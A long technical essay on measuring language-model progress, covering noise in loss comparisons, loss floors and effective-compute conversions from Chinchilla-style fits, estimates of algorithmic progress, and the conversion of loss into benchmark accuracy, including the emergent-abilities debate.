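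The √2 formula assumes independent errors, so it overstates the error for some kinds of noise. An unusually hard passage in the common text, for example, raises every model's loss, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, the error of the difference drops from 1.41 × s to 0.45 × s. Errors from changes in tokenizer or data mix don't cancel like this, and more test text doesn't reduce them.

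### Lines, windows and smoothing

An analyst with more than two reports can reduce the noise by using all of them. A least-squares line through the four yearly losses has a slope of 0.106 nats per year, with a standard error of 0.009 if s is 0.02. This estimate is precise, but a line has a constant slope, so it can't show a change in growth. The first and last losses lie above the line and the middle two lie below it, which usually means the true curve is bending.

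A rolling window fits a separate line to each run of neighboring reports. With three reports per window, the yearly series gives slopes of 0.125 and then 0.085, each with a standard error of 0.014. The slowdown of 0.04 is about twice its own standard error, which is stronger evidence than comparing neighboring gains provided. But each window averages over two years, so a sudden change in the middle would look gradual. Jafari and colleagues recommend testing for sudden breaks and estimating growth separately on each side, which requires far more than four reports.

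They also suggest a Kalman smoother, which assumes that the true values follow a trend whose slope drifts over time, and that each reported value is the true one plus noise. It estimates the whole path at once, using the reports before and after each date. The estimate depends on how much drift the analyst allows. With no drift, the smoother returns the straight line and a constant growth of 0.106, while with a lot of drift it returns nearly the raw gains of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. An analyst with a long series can check which setting fits better, but four losses are too few for that, so whether growth appears to have slowed depends largely on the analyst's assumption. The latest growth rate is also the least certain, because there are no later reports to correct it.

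A straight-line fit is the safest summary of average growth when the series is short. For detecting a change in growth, a rolling window is easier to check than a smoother because readers can see which reports went into each estimate.

### The choice of dates and models

A model can be dated in several ways. Training ends on one day, the developer's staff may start using the model on another, and the public gets it later. Release can also be gradual. Google told Wan and colleagues that it may start with internal tests, then give a model to trusted outside testers, and then open it to a small share of users.

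A constant delay between training and release doesn't affect the measured growth rate, but a changing delay does. Suppose two models finish training a year apart, and the second improves on the first by 0.10 nats. If the developer holds the first back for seven months and the second for one month, the releases are six months apart. Growth is 0.10 nats per year when measured between the ends of training and 0.20 when measured between releases. The date of first internal use makes the most sense for testing whether AI speeds up its own development, because a model can help researchers from then on. The end of training is better for tracking technical progress, and release is better for studying effects on the public. Most public series use the release date because developers announce it more consistently than the other two.

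The choice of models matters at least as much. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database, counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, and such a list can include small, cheap models as well as large ones. Suppose the developer in the yearly series also releases a small model with a loss of 2.10 halfway between years 2 and 3. Calculating growth between consecutive releases then gives −0.30 followed by +0.44 nats per year, although the developer's best models improved steadily.

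Restricting the series to frontier models, those that were the best yet when they came out, removes these swings but also selects for lucky measurements. If ten models all have a true loss of 2.00 and each measurement has an error of 0.02, the lowest of the ten measurements will on average be about 1.97, an apparent improvement of 0.03 without any progress. Frontier growth also can't be negative, so a real setback shows up only as a long wait for the next record.

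Ranking models by pretraining loss can also misidentify the frontier. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to time pressure from competitors, which made it more practical to scale up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 could therefore have had a higher pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 despite being more capable, in which case a frontier based on pretraining loss would exclude it.

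### The loss curve inside one training run

Open projects publish thousands of loss values from each training run, which might seem to solve the shortage of data. But these values describe how one model learns, not how fast developers improve their models. The loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Even late in a run, though, it falls quickly by the standards of progress between models. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 100 billion training tokens to a trillion lowers the loss by about 0.16 nats. If a run of a trillion tokens takes 100 days at a steady pace, that gain comes in the last 90 days and is equivalent to 0.66 nats per year. That is about seven times the growth between models in the middle of the yearly series, and it comes from one model reading more text. (The formula describes finished runs, so the real loss partway through would be somewhat higher.)

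Mircea and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that training loss curves are close to two straight lines when loss and training steps are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Improvement slows abruptly early in training, which they call loss deceleration. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. They propose that the slowdown occurs because training examples begin to push the model's weights in opposing directions, so improving on some examples makes the model worse at others.

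This kind of slowdown occurs in every run and isn't evidence that progress between models is slowing. Comparing models before they finish training also distorts growth estimates, because one may have passed its slowdown while the other hasn't. Estimates of growth between models should therefore use only each model's loss at the end of its run.

### How many reports the elasticity test needs

Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of reports their test requires. To detect an elasticity of 1 + δ, the analyst needs about

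m = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (δ² × τ²)

growth estimates. Here σ is the spread of log growth and τ the spread of log capability. The other two numbers come from the normal distribution: z₁ is 1.645 for a test at the 5 percent level, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Their sum squared is 6.18. If σ and τ are both 0.5 and the true elasticity is 1.5, then m is 6.18/0.25, or about 25. An elasticity of 1.1 would take about 618.

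Jafari and colleagues incorrectly define σ as the total spread of log growth. If the elasticity is 1.5 and log capability has a spread of 0.5, log growth has a spread of 0.75 even without noise. The formula works if σ is instead the scatter of log growth around the fitted line.

The number of growth estimates the test needs also depends on the reference loss, which affects τ, the spread of log capability. In the yearly series, τ is 0.32 with a reference loss of 2.20 but only 0.07 with a reference loss of 3.00. If σ stays at 0.5, the test would need about 62 estimates in the first case and about 1,350 in the second.

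Adding more reports doesn't remove the bias in the estimated elasticity. The test pairs each growth rate with the capability at the end of the same interval, and both contain the same measurement error. A loss measured too low raises both, which biases the estimate upward. Pairing growth with the capability at the start of the interval biases it downward. Using the average of the two capabilities makes the errors roughly cancel.

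Collecting even 25 growth estimates from one developer would take more than 14 years if s is 0.02 nats, growth is near 0.10 nats per year and the scatter is 0.5, which corresponds to reports about seven months apart. Publishing twice as often would double the scatter and quadruple the number of estimates needed, stretching the wait to about 29 years. Fitting a curve directly to the losses would waste less information, because the errors in neighboring differences partly cancel. But growth could not continue at 0.10 nats per year for 14 years, because that would lower the loss by about 1.4 nats, and the yearly series begins only about 0.5 nats above a floor of 1.69.

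## Converting loss into equivalent training compute

Each further reduction of a tenth of a nat in loss takes more computing power than the one before. Researchers have measured how quickly this requirement grows, so an analyst can convert a model's loss into the training compute normally needed to reach it. The resulting scale has a true zero and a physical unit, the arithmetic operation. But the result depends heavily on the loss floor, which cancels out of the canonical index of Jafari and colleagues.

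### From excess loss to compute

In many experiments, excess loss falls roughly as a power of training compute:

loss − floor = K / C^γ.

Here C is the training compute, while K and the compute exponent γ are constants for a given training method and text. If γ is 0.154, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining excess loss. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, or about 90 times.

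Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−ln(loss − floor) = γ × ln C − ln K.

So minus the logarithm of the excess loss is just the logarithm of compute, multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. Solving for C gives

effective compute = (K / (loss − floor))^(1/γ).

Equivalent training compute is the compute that a fixed reference method would need to reach the same loss as the model being measured. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an equivalent definition: the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer uses 10^24 operations to reach a loss for which the reference method would need 5 × 10^24, the efficiency gain is 5.

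When an analyst compares yearly gains in the logarithm of effective compute, K cancels out and γ multiplies every gain by the same factor. Changing either constant therefore cannot turn a slowdown into an acceleration, but changing the loss floor can.

Effective compute is measured on a ratio scale, so percentage growth rates make sense. Using it to measure capability also requires assuming that every tenfold increase improves what models can do by the same amount, and the scaling law doesn't provide evidence for that.

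### The Chinchilla fit and its correction

The best-known constants come from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models and used the results to design a larger one called Chinchilla. Their formula adds two terms to the floor, A/N^α for the number of parameters N and B/D^β for the number of training tokens D. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the developer keeps to that balance, both terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the compute exponent is

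γ = αβ/(α + β).

The printed exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give a γ of 0.154.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colors of the points in one of the original paper's figures. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed.

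| Fit | Floor | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 49 times |

(The formula also circulates with a floor of 1.61, the value in the earlier example with 100 billion parameters. That lowers every predicted loss by 0.08 but leaves the excess unchanged.)

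The refit is the better choice for these data. It fits the points more closely and implies an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 for the original constants. DeepMind used a ratio of about 20 for Chinchilla, and its two other methods supported it.

Besiroglu and colleagues also objected that the original fit was implausibly precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that sets the best model size, and an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently checked the precision by reading 115 points from a figure, and got an interval about 0.045 wide. Both checks are consistent with the Chinchilla study's main advice, to increase parameters and data in step. The estimate of the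 floor is much less certain. Even if the formula has the right shape, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate has a standard error of 0.03.

### The yearly series under two floors

The table assumes the four yearly losses came from the same text and tokenizer as the Chinchilla losses. It converts them using the printed constants and then the refit ones, with the refit loss floor rounded to 1.82. Each log gain is how much the logarithm of excess loss fell since the previous year, and each multiple is the corresponding growth in effective compute.

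| Year | Loss | Log gain, floor 1.69 | Compute multiple | Log gain, floor 1.82 | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.35 | 9.7 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.33 | 8.3 | 0.57 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 7.7 | 0.77 | 76 |

Measured by raw loss, progress slowed by more than half. With a floor of 1.69 it is nearly steady, and with a floor of 1.82 it accelerates. Successive log gains shrink for any floor below about 1.72 and grow for any floor between 1.75 and the last loss. The conclusion changes from slowing to accelerating between these two thresholds, a range as wide as one standard error of the refitted floor.

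The two formulas agree closely in the range covered by the data, and both imply that reaching a loss of 2.20 takes about 4 × 10^21 operations. For a loss of 1.88, however, the printed constants give 2.7 × 10^24 operations and the refit gives 1.3 × 10^26, which is 47 times as much. The color scale in the Chinchilla figure ended at a loss of 2.00, so the last two models in the series have lower losses than any it showed.

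A short calculation explains why the disagreement grows. Raising the floor by a small amount e raises −ln(loss − floor) by about e/(loss − floor). With a floor of 1.69, an error of 0.01 changes the first model's index by 0.02 and the last model's by 0.05. With a floor of 1.82, it changes the last model's index by 0.17. The log gain between two models therefore changes by

e × (1/later excess − 1/earlier excess),

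which becomes very large as the later excess approaches zero. A floor set too high tends to make progress look as if it is accelerating, and one set too low tends to make it look as if it is slowing down. At two standard errors above the refitted value, the floor would be about 1.877, almost exactly the loss of the last model, and that model's effective compute would be enormous.

The conversion magnifies errors in the measured loss in the same way. If the developer measures the last loss 0.02 too low, a 1 percent error, its estimated effective compute doubles with the lower floor and rises almost tenfold with the higher one. A developer whose loss fell by the same number of nats every year would also always appear to be speeding up on this scale, because each fall would remove a larger share of the remaining excess above the floor.

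### How firmly training runs fix the floor

More careful fitting has limited value, because curves that match the same training runs equally well can give very different compute estimates when extrapolated. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the five-constant formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3 runs. They then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between the most and least optimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. The search may have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges could be wider.

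Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the usual method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible. But the problem remains even when the fits are nearly optimal. In an artificial data set with a single measure of scale, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with fitting errors within 1 percent of the minimum. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

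The constants can compensate for one another, so a high floor with a steep exponent gives almost the same curve as a low floor with a shallow exponent over the range researchers have tested. The curves separate only beyond that range, which is how the two Chinchilla fits can agree at a loss of 2.20 and disagree badly at 1.88. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits instead of a single curve. An analyst estimating growth rates should likewise calculate the yearly gains for every plausible floor, using the best-fitting exponent for each.

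Newer data don't necessarily give a tighter estimate. Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on a recent open corpus, Dolma-3. Their floor was 1.35, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 1.6. With the central exponents, halving the excess takes about 57 times the compute. That figure falls to 28 times if both exponents are at the top of their intervals and rises to 132 times if both are at the bottom. The floor is lower than Chinchilla's, but the models were trained on different text, so this isn't evidence that either estimate is wrong.

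Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured two public models, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. If γ were 0.178, the gain in effective compute between them would be about 5,100-fold with the central estimate of the floor and 29-fold with the lowest. A lower floor would normally come with a smaller exponent, which would bring the two estimates closer together, but these two losses still wouldn't justify quoting a single figure.

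### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers have mostly used this scale to distinguish between reductions in loss due to larger training runs and those due to better methods. Dividing a model's effective compute by its actual compute gives the efficiency gain from better methods, usually called algorithmic progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the first large estimate of this kind in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected published results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. This gave them about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-standing collections of test text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each training token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year.

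In their preferred model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Larger training runs still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero in most versions because they could hardly estimate it from their data. They report that adding a floor didn't change the doubling time in practice. They were comparing the effects of time and compute on the same losses, so a distortion of the loss scale affects both and partly cancels. The distortion doesn't cancel when an analyst converts a series of losses into effective compute and looks for acceleration.

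#### Selection bias

The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, the fit underestimates the benefit of data and attributes too much of the improvement to time. Whitfill simulated true progress of 45 percent a year. The estimate was 93 percent when developers with better methods used smaller datasets, and 16.5 percent when they used larger ones.

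The bias may be large. Whitfill notes that controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. A rough correction would make estimated progress nine times slower and lengthen the doubling time to more than six years.

But the missing floor can explain most of that gap. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.22, of which only 0.20 comes from limited data. One percent more data lowers the total loss by about 0.03 percent, so fitting a formula without a floor should give an exponent near 0.03 even without selection bias. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the measured yearly improvement, so the ratio of that improvement to the exponent, which sets the rate of progress, changes much less. Whitfill's objection still stands, but the ninefold correction is probably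 far too large, and the bias could go in either direction.

#### Gains that depend on scale

A more basic problem is that a better method may save a different share of compute at different scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. After they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its compute exponent was higher.

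By contrast, reversing several later improvements to the Transformer left its exponent almost unchanged, and most of them saved less than half of the compute when tested individually. Their effects also overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, a modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM in the small-scale tests, but the measured figure was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level the trend among notable models had reached in 2023. At that scale, they account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. They put the corresponding total from Ho and colleagues at 22,000-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 to the 3,360-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7. At 10^16 operations, the gain over the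 same period could be only about 20-fold.

If exponents differ, the rate of progress depends on the reference method. Let γ_ref be the exponent of the reference method and γ_new that of the new one. With the same floor for both, setting their excess losses equal gives

effective compute = constant × C^(γ_new/γ_ref).

If the ratio of the exponents is 1.35, effective compute grows faster than actual compute even when algorithms don't improve. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.35 is 1.64, so an unchanged training method would appear to become 64 percent more efficient every year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get larger but are otherwise identical. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

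This argument seems right, and it applies to any growth rate in effective compute. The size of the effect is less certain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. The exponents also vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 for their Transformers, with a different tokenizer and text from Chinchilla's. With that exponent, halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute, compared with 91 times under the printed Chinchilla constants.

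In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues agree that the usual formula, capability = algorithms × compute, is wrong if gains depend on scale. As an extreme alternative they suggest

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute,

where better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With compute at 100, improving algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but going from 100 to 200 adds nothing. They also offer another explanation for the findings. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, the historical pattern says less about how much they could have achieved with a fixed amount of compute.

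#### Newer estimates

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the training text as well as the methods. Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public body of text to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. Better text multiplied efficiency by 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

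Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, fits a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including the effect of post-training. A personal best guess published in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

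| Estimate | Period | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss of published models | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss in small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025 | Benchmark scores of small models | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Capability of released models, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
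| Epoch AI | Recent years | Author's judgment, including post-training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The newer estimates measure something broader than the older ones, so these figures don't show that algorithmic progress sped up after 2023. For pretraining alone, a gain of two- to threefold a year at large scale fits the loss-based evidence, but Epoch AI's updated interval for the estimate by Ho and colleagues runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The two estimates that include post-training also count its benefits more fully than the compute it uses, because developers rarely publish that amount.

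### Improvements that don't lower the loss

Effective compute calculated from pretraining loss does not capture gains from post-training or from reasoning at run time, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Allowing more steps can improve the answers without changing the model's weights or its loss on ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. Researchers had to derive that figure from science and mathematics benchmarks because the gain did not appear in the loss. A scale based on pretraining loss therefore understates recent progress, much of which came from improvements made after pretraining.

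Because the gain from better training data depends on the test text, Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores instead of loss. The two measures disagreed at 10^19 operations, where a recipe called NeoX scored lower than the older GPT-2 recipe on benchmarks but had a lower loss on a held-out set of educational web pages. Noise in the benchmarks may explain that result. In another comparison, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on ordinary web pages. The benchmarks mostly tested everyday English, so learning the other material did little to raise scores. The Pile models would probably have done better than the web-page models on a test text made of patents.

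Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also makes the compute figures misleading. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the model it learned from and took only 3 percent of the training compute. Analysts usually leave out the compute spent on the larger model, so the reduction looks like the result of a better algorithm. But a developer can't use distillation to surpass its best existing model.

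The conversion also assumes that the reference method never runs out of new text. Qin and colleagues found that when a developer spent extra compute on repeating or paraphrasing the same documents, the added text helped less and less, and its total benefit leveled off. In their formula, a model of a given size trained on a fixed body of text has a lowest possible loss, which is above the floor no matter how much compute is used. If the reference method is confined to that model size and that text, a newer model with a loss below this limit has no finite effective compute.

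## Converting loss into benchmark accuracy

Effective compute has a physical unit, but it doesn't measure which questions a model can answer. To estimate this, researchers convert loss into benchmark accuracy, usually with an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss, and the curve lets a developer forecast a large model's score before paying to train it. But accuracy is a poor scale for measuring growth because the curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. On the first curve worked through below, reducing loss by 0.10 nats adds less than half a percentage point of accuracy in one place and almost 29 points in another.

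### The two-step method

The first step predicts a model's answer loss (its loss on a benchmark's correct answers) from its size and amount of training data, using the Chinchilla formula with new constants for each benchmark. The second step turns the answer loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, the standard S-shaped curve:

accuracy = chance + (1 − chance) / (1 + exp(k × (loss − midpoint))).

Chance is the expected score from random guessing, such as 25 percent with four options. At the midpoint, accuracy is halfway between chance and 100 percent. A larger steepness, k, makes accuracy rise over a narrower range of losses.

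Suppose we convert the four yearly losses into accuracy on a benchmark with four answer options, using a curve with a steepness of 20. With a midpoint of 1.95, accuracy rises from 25.5 to 85.2 percent. The table also includes an easier benchmark, which models do well on at a higher loss, and a harder one.

| Year | Loss | Accuracy, easier benchmark (midpoint 2.10) | Accuracy, medium benchmark (midpoint 1.95) | Accuracy, harder benchmark (midpoint 1.80) |
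|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 33.9% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 79.8% | 33.9% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 96.4% | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 1.88 | 99.1% | 85.2% | 37.6% |

On the medium benchmark, the yearly gains are 8.4, 28.6 and 22.7 points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the gains in raw loss shrink every year. Progress slows sharply on the easier benchmark and accelerates throughout on the harder one.

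An analyst who knows the chance level can undo the distortion in principle. Rearranging the sigmoid gives

ln((accuracy − chance) / (1 − accuracy)) = k × (midpoint − loss).

For the medium benchmark, the left side is −5, −2, 0 and 1.4 in the four years. The gains of 3, 2 and 1.4 are proportional to the improvements in loss. But this works well only in the middle of the curve. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 25.5 percent would score below 25 percent, where the logarithm is undefined, more than a third of the time. Near 100 percent, a few questions can change the result just as much.

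### The OLMo task ladder

The best-documented early test of the method is *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI. The team forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They based the forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, training each size on one, two, five and ten times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute of the two target models.

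The team fitted the constants in the loss formula to the 16 final losses. They fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from partway through training. They estimated the curve's upper and lower limits from the data, but added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to prevent poor fits on noisy benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 7B model, forecast and actual | 13B model, forecast and actual | Gain from 7B to 13B, forecast and actual |
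|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 48.4, 49.0 | 51.3, 51.6 | 2.9, 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 82.5, 81.3 | 85.3, 83.2 | 2.8, 1.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6, 84.6 | 77.2, 87.2 | 0.6, 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5, 61.9 | 52.7, 63.8 | 1.2, 1.9 |

The forecasts came within about 2 points on four of the eight benchmarks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The two ARC forecasts were far too low because the loss formula overestimated the loss and the sigmoid underestimated the accuracy even for the true loss. The team had dropped two benchmarks on which the small models' accuracy didn't rise steadily, so a developer should expect larger errors on an arbitrary new test.

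For measuring growth, the gain between the two models matters more than either score. The forecast and actual gains both averaged about 1.5 points across the eight benchmarks. When the forecasts for both models erred in the same direction, as on ARC-Challenge, the errors mostly canceled. Forecast gains on individual benchmarks were still off by an average of 0.8 points, about half the average gain. The canceling depended on the two models sharing a training recipe, which successive commercial releases rarely do.

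Loss on ordinary web text sometimes predicted accuracy better than answer loss did. When Bhagia and colleagues used it instead, the prediction error for the 7B model on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.9 to 1.4 percent of the model's score, but on HellaSwag the error rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

A team at Apple has since found that forecasts can do better without the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and then fitted

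−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where C is training compute. This curve is also S-shaped. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the right side, a model that starts at 1 percent goes to 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 percent. The gains rise and then fall even though compute grows by the same factor each time.

They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. To test the formula, they fitted it to the runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with a sigmoid. Loss and accuracy were closely linked on all the benchmarks, so they attribute the two-step method's larger error to its extra step, in which the sigmoid magnifies errors in the predicted loss.

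That is good evidence for forecasting with a fixed recipe, but it is less useful for measuring past progress. The formula's only input is compute, so it cannot represent better training methods, and its constants depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues switched from a mixture of web text, code and mathematics to web text alone, the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they report that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks.

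### The dispute over emergent abilities

The flat start of the curve is central to a long-running debate about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability, and neither would a growth rate based on past scores.

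A 2023 paper led by Rylan Schaeffer argued that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. Accuracy and exact-match scores jumped while the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens improved smoothly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces the argument to a score of the form x^n, which seems to jump if one tests only a few widely spaced models. Suppose a test counts a ten-token answer as right only if every token is right. A model with a 0.5 chance of getting each token right passes 0.1 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gives pass rates of 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 percent.

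The medium benchmark has the same property. A researcher who tested only the models from years 0 and 2 would see accuracy jump from about chance to 62.5 percent. Testing the year-1 model as well would show the start of the rise.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled in such gaps with about 100 public models. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth sigmoid, and curves fitted to models weaker than Llama-2 7B accurately predicted the rise in stronger models. The horizontal axis was a capability measure built from several benchmarks, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. A tenfold increase in compute moved Llama-2 models about three times as far as Pythia models on the main component of this measure.

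The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions the metric argument, citing tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also questions the 2023 paper's criterion for emergence, which required the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference. This standard is very strict, given that the whole rise on the medium benchmark is less than three times the median yearly gain.

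#### How wrong answers blur the link to compute

Schaeffer's later work also complicates the 2023 argument. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute at each step of the conversion from loss to accuracy.

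On ARC-Challenge, scores had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high when the score was the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

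The wrong options weaken the link between compute and accuracy. As in the earlier breathing-mask example, two models can give the correct answer the same probability, yet only one gets the question right. Shifts in probability among the wrong options don't average out over many questions, because they affect the score only when a wrong option is competitive with the correct one. Switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the option probabilities, didn't restore the link. The 2023 paper had used the Brier score as one of its smoother metrics, so scores on a smooth metric can still be hard to predict.

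#### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to the metric argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of exams in Chinese, and grade-school math problems in each language), models of every size stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. On the two sets of exams, the probability of the correct answer began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did.

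So for these exams, the metric can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for a true threshold is weaker, because a smooth sigmoid can look just as flat. On the medium benchmark, accuracy is 25.07 percent at a loss of 2.30. Even MMLU, with 14,000 questions, has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, which is too large to distinguish that accuracy from 25 percent. The value of 2.2 is also specific to one tokenizer and one body of text.

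This disagreement matters little for measuring growth rates. While models score at chance on a benchmark, their accuracy doesn't show how fast they are improving. Once the score starts to rise, much of the apparent acceleration comes from the shape of the curve relating loss to accuracy.

### Models with equal loss and different scores

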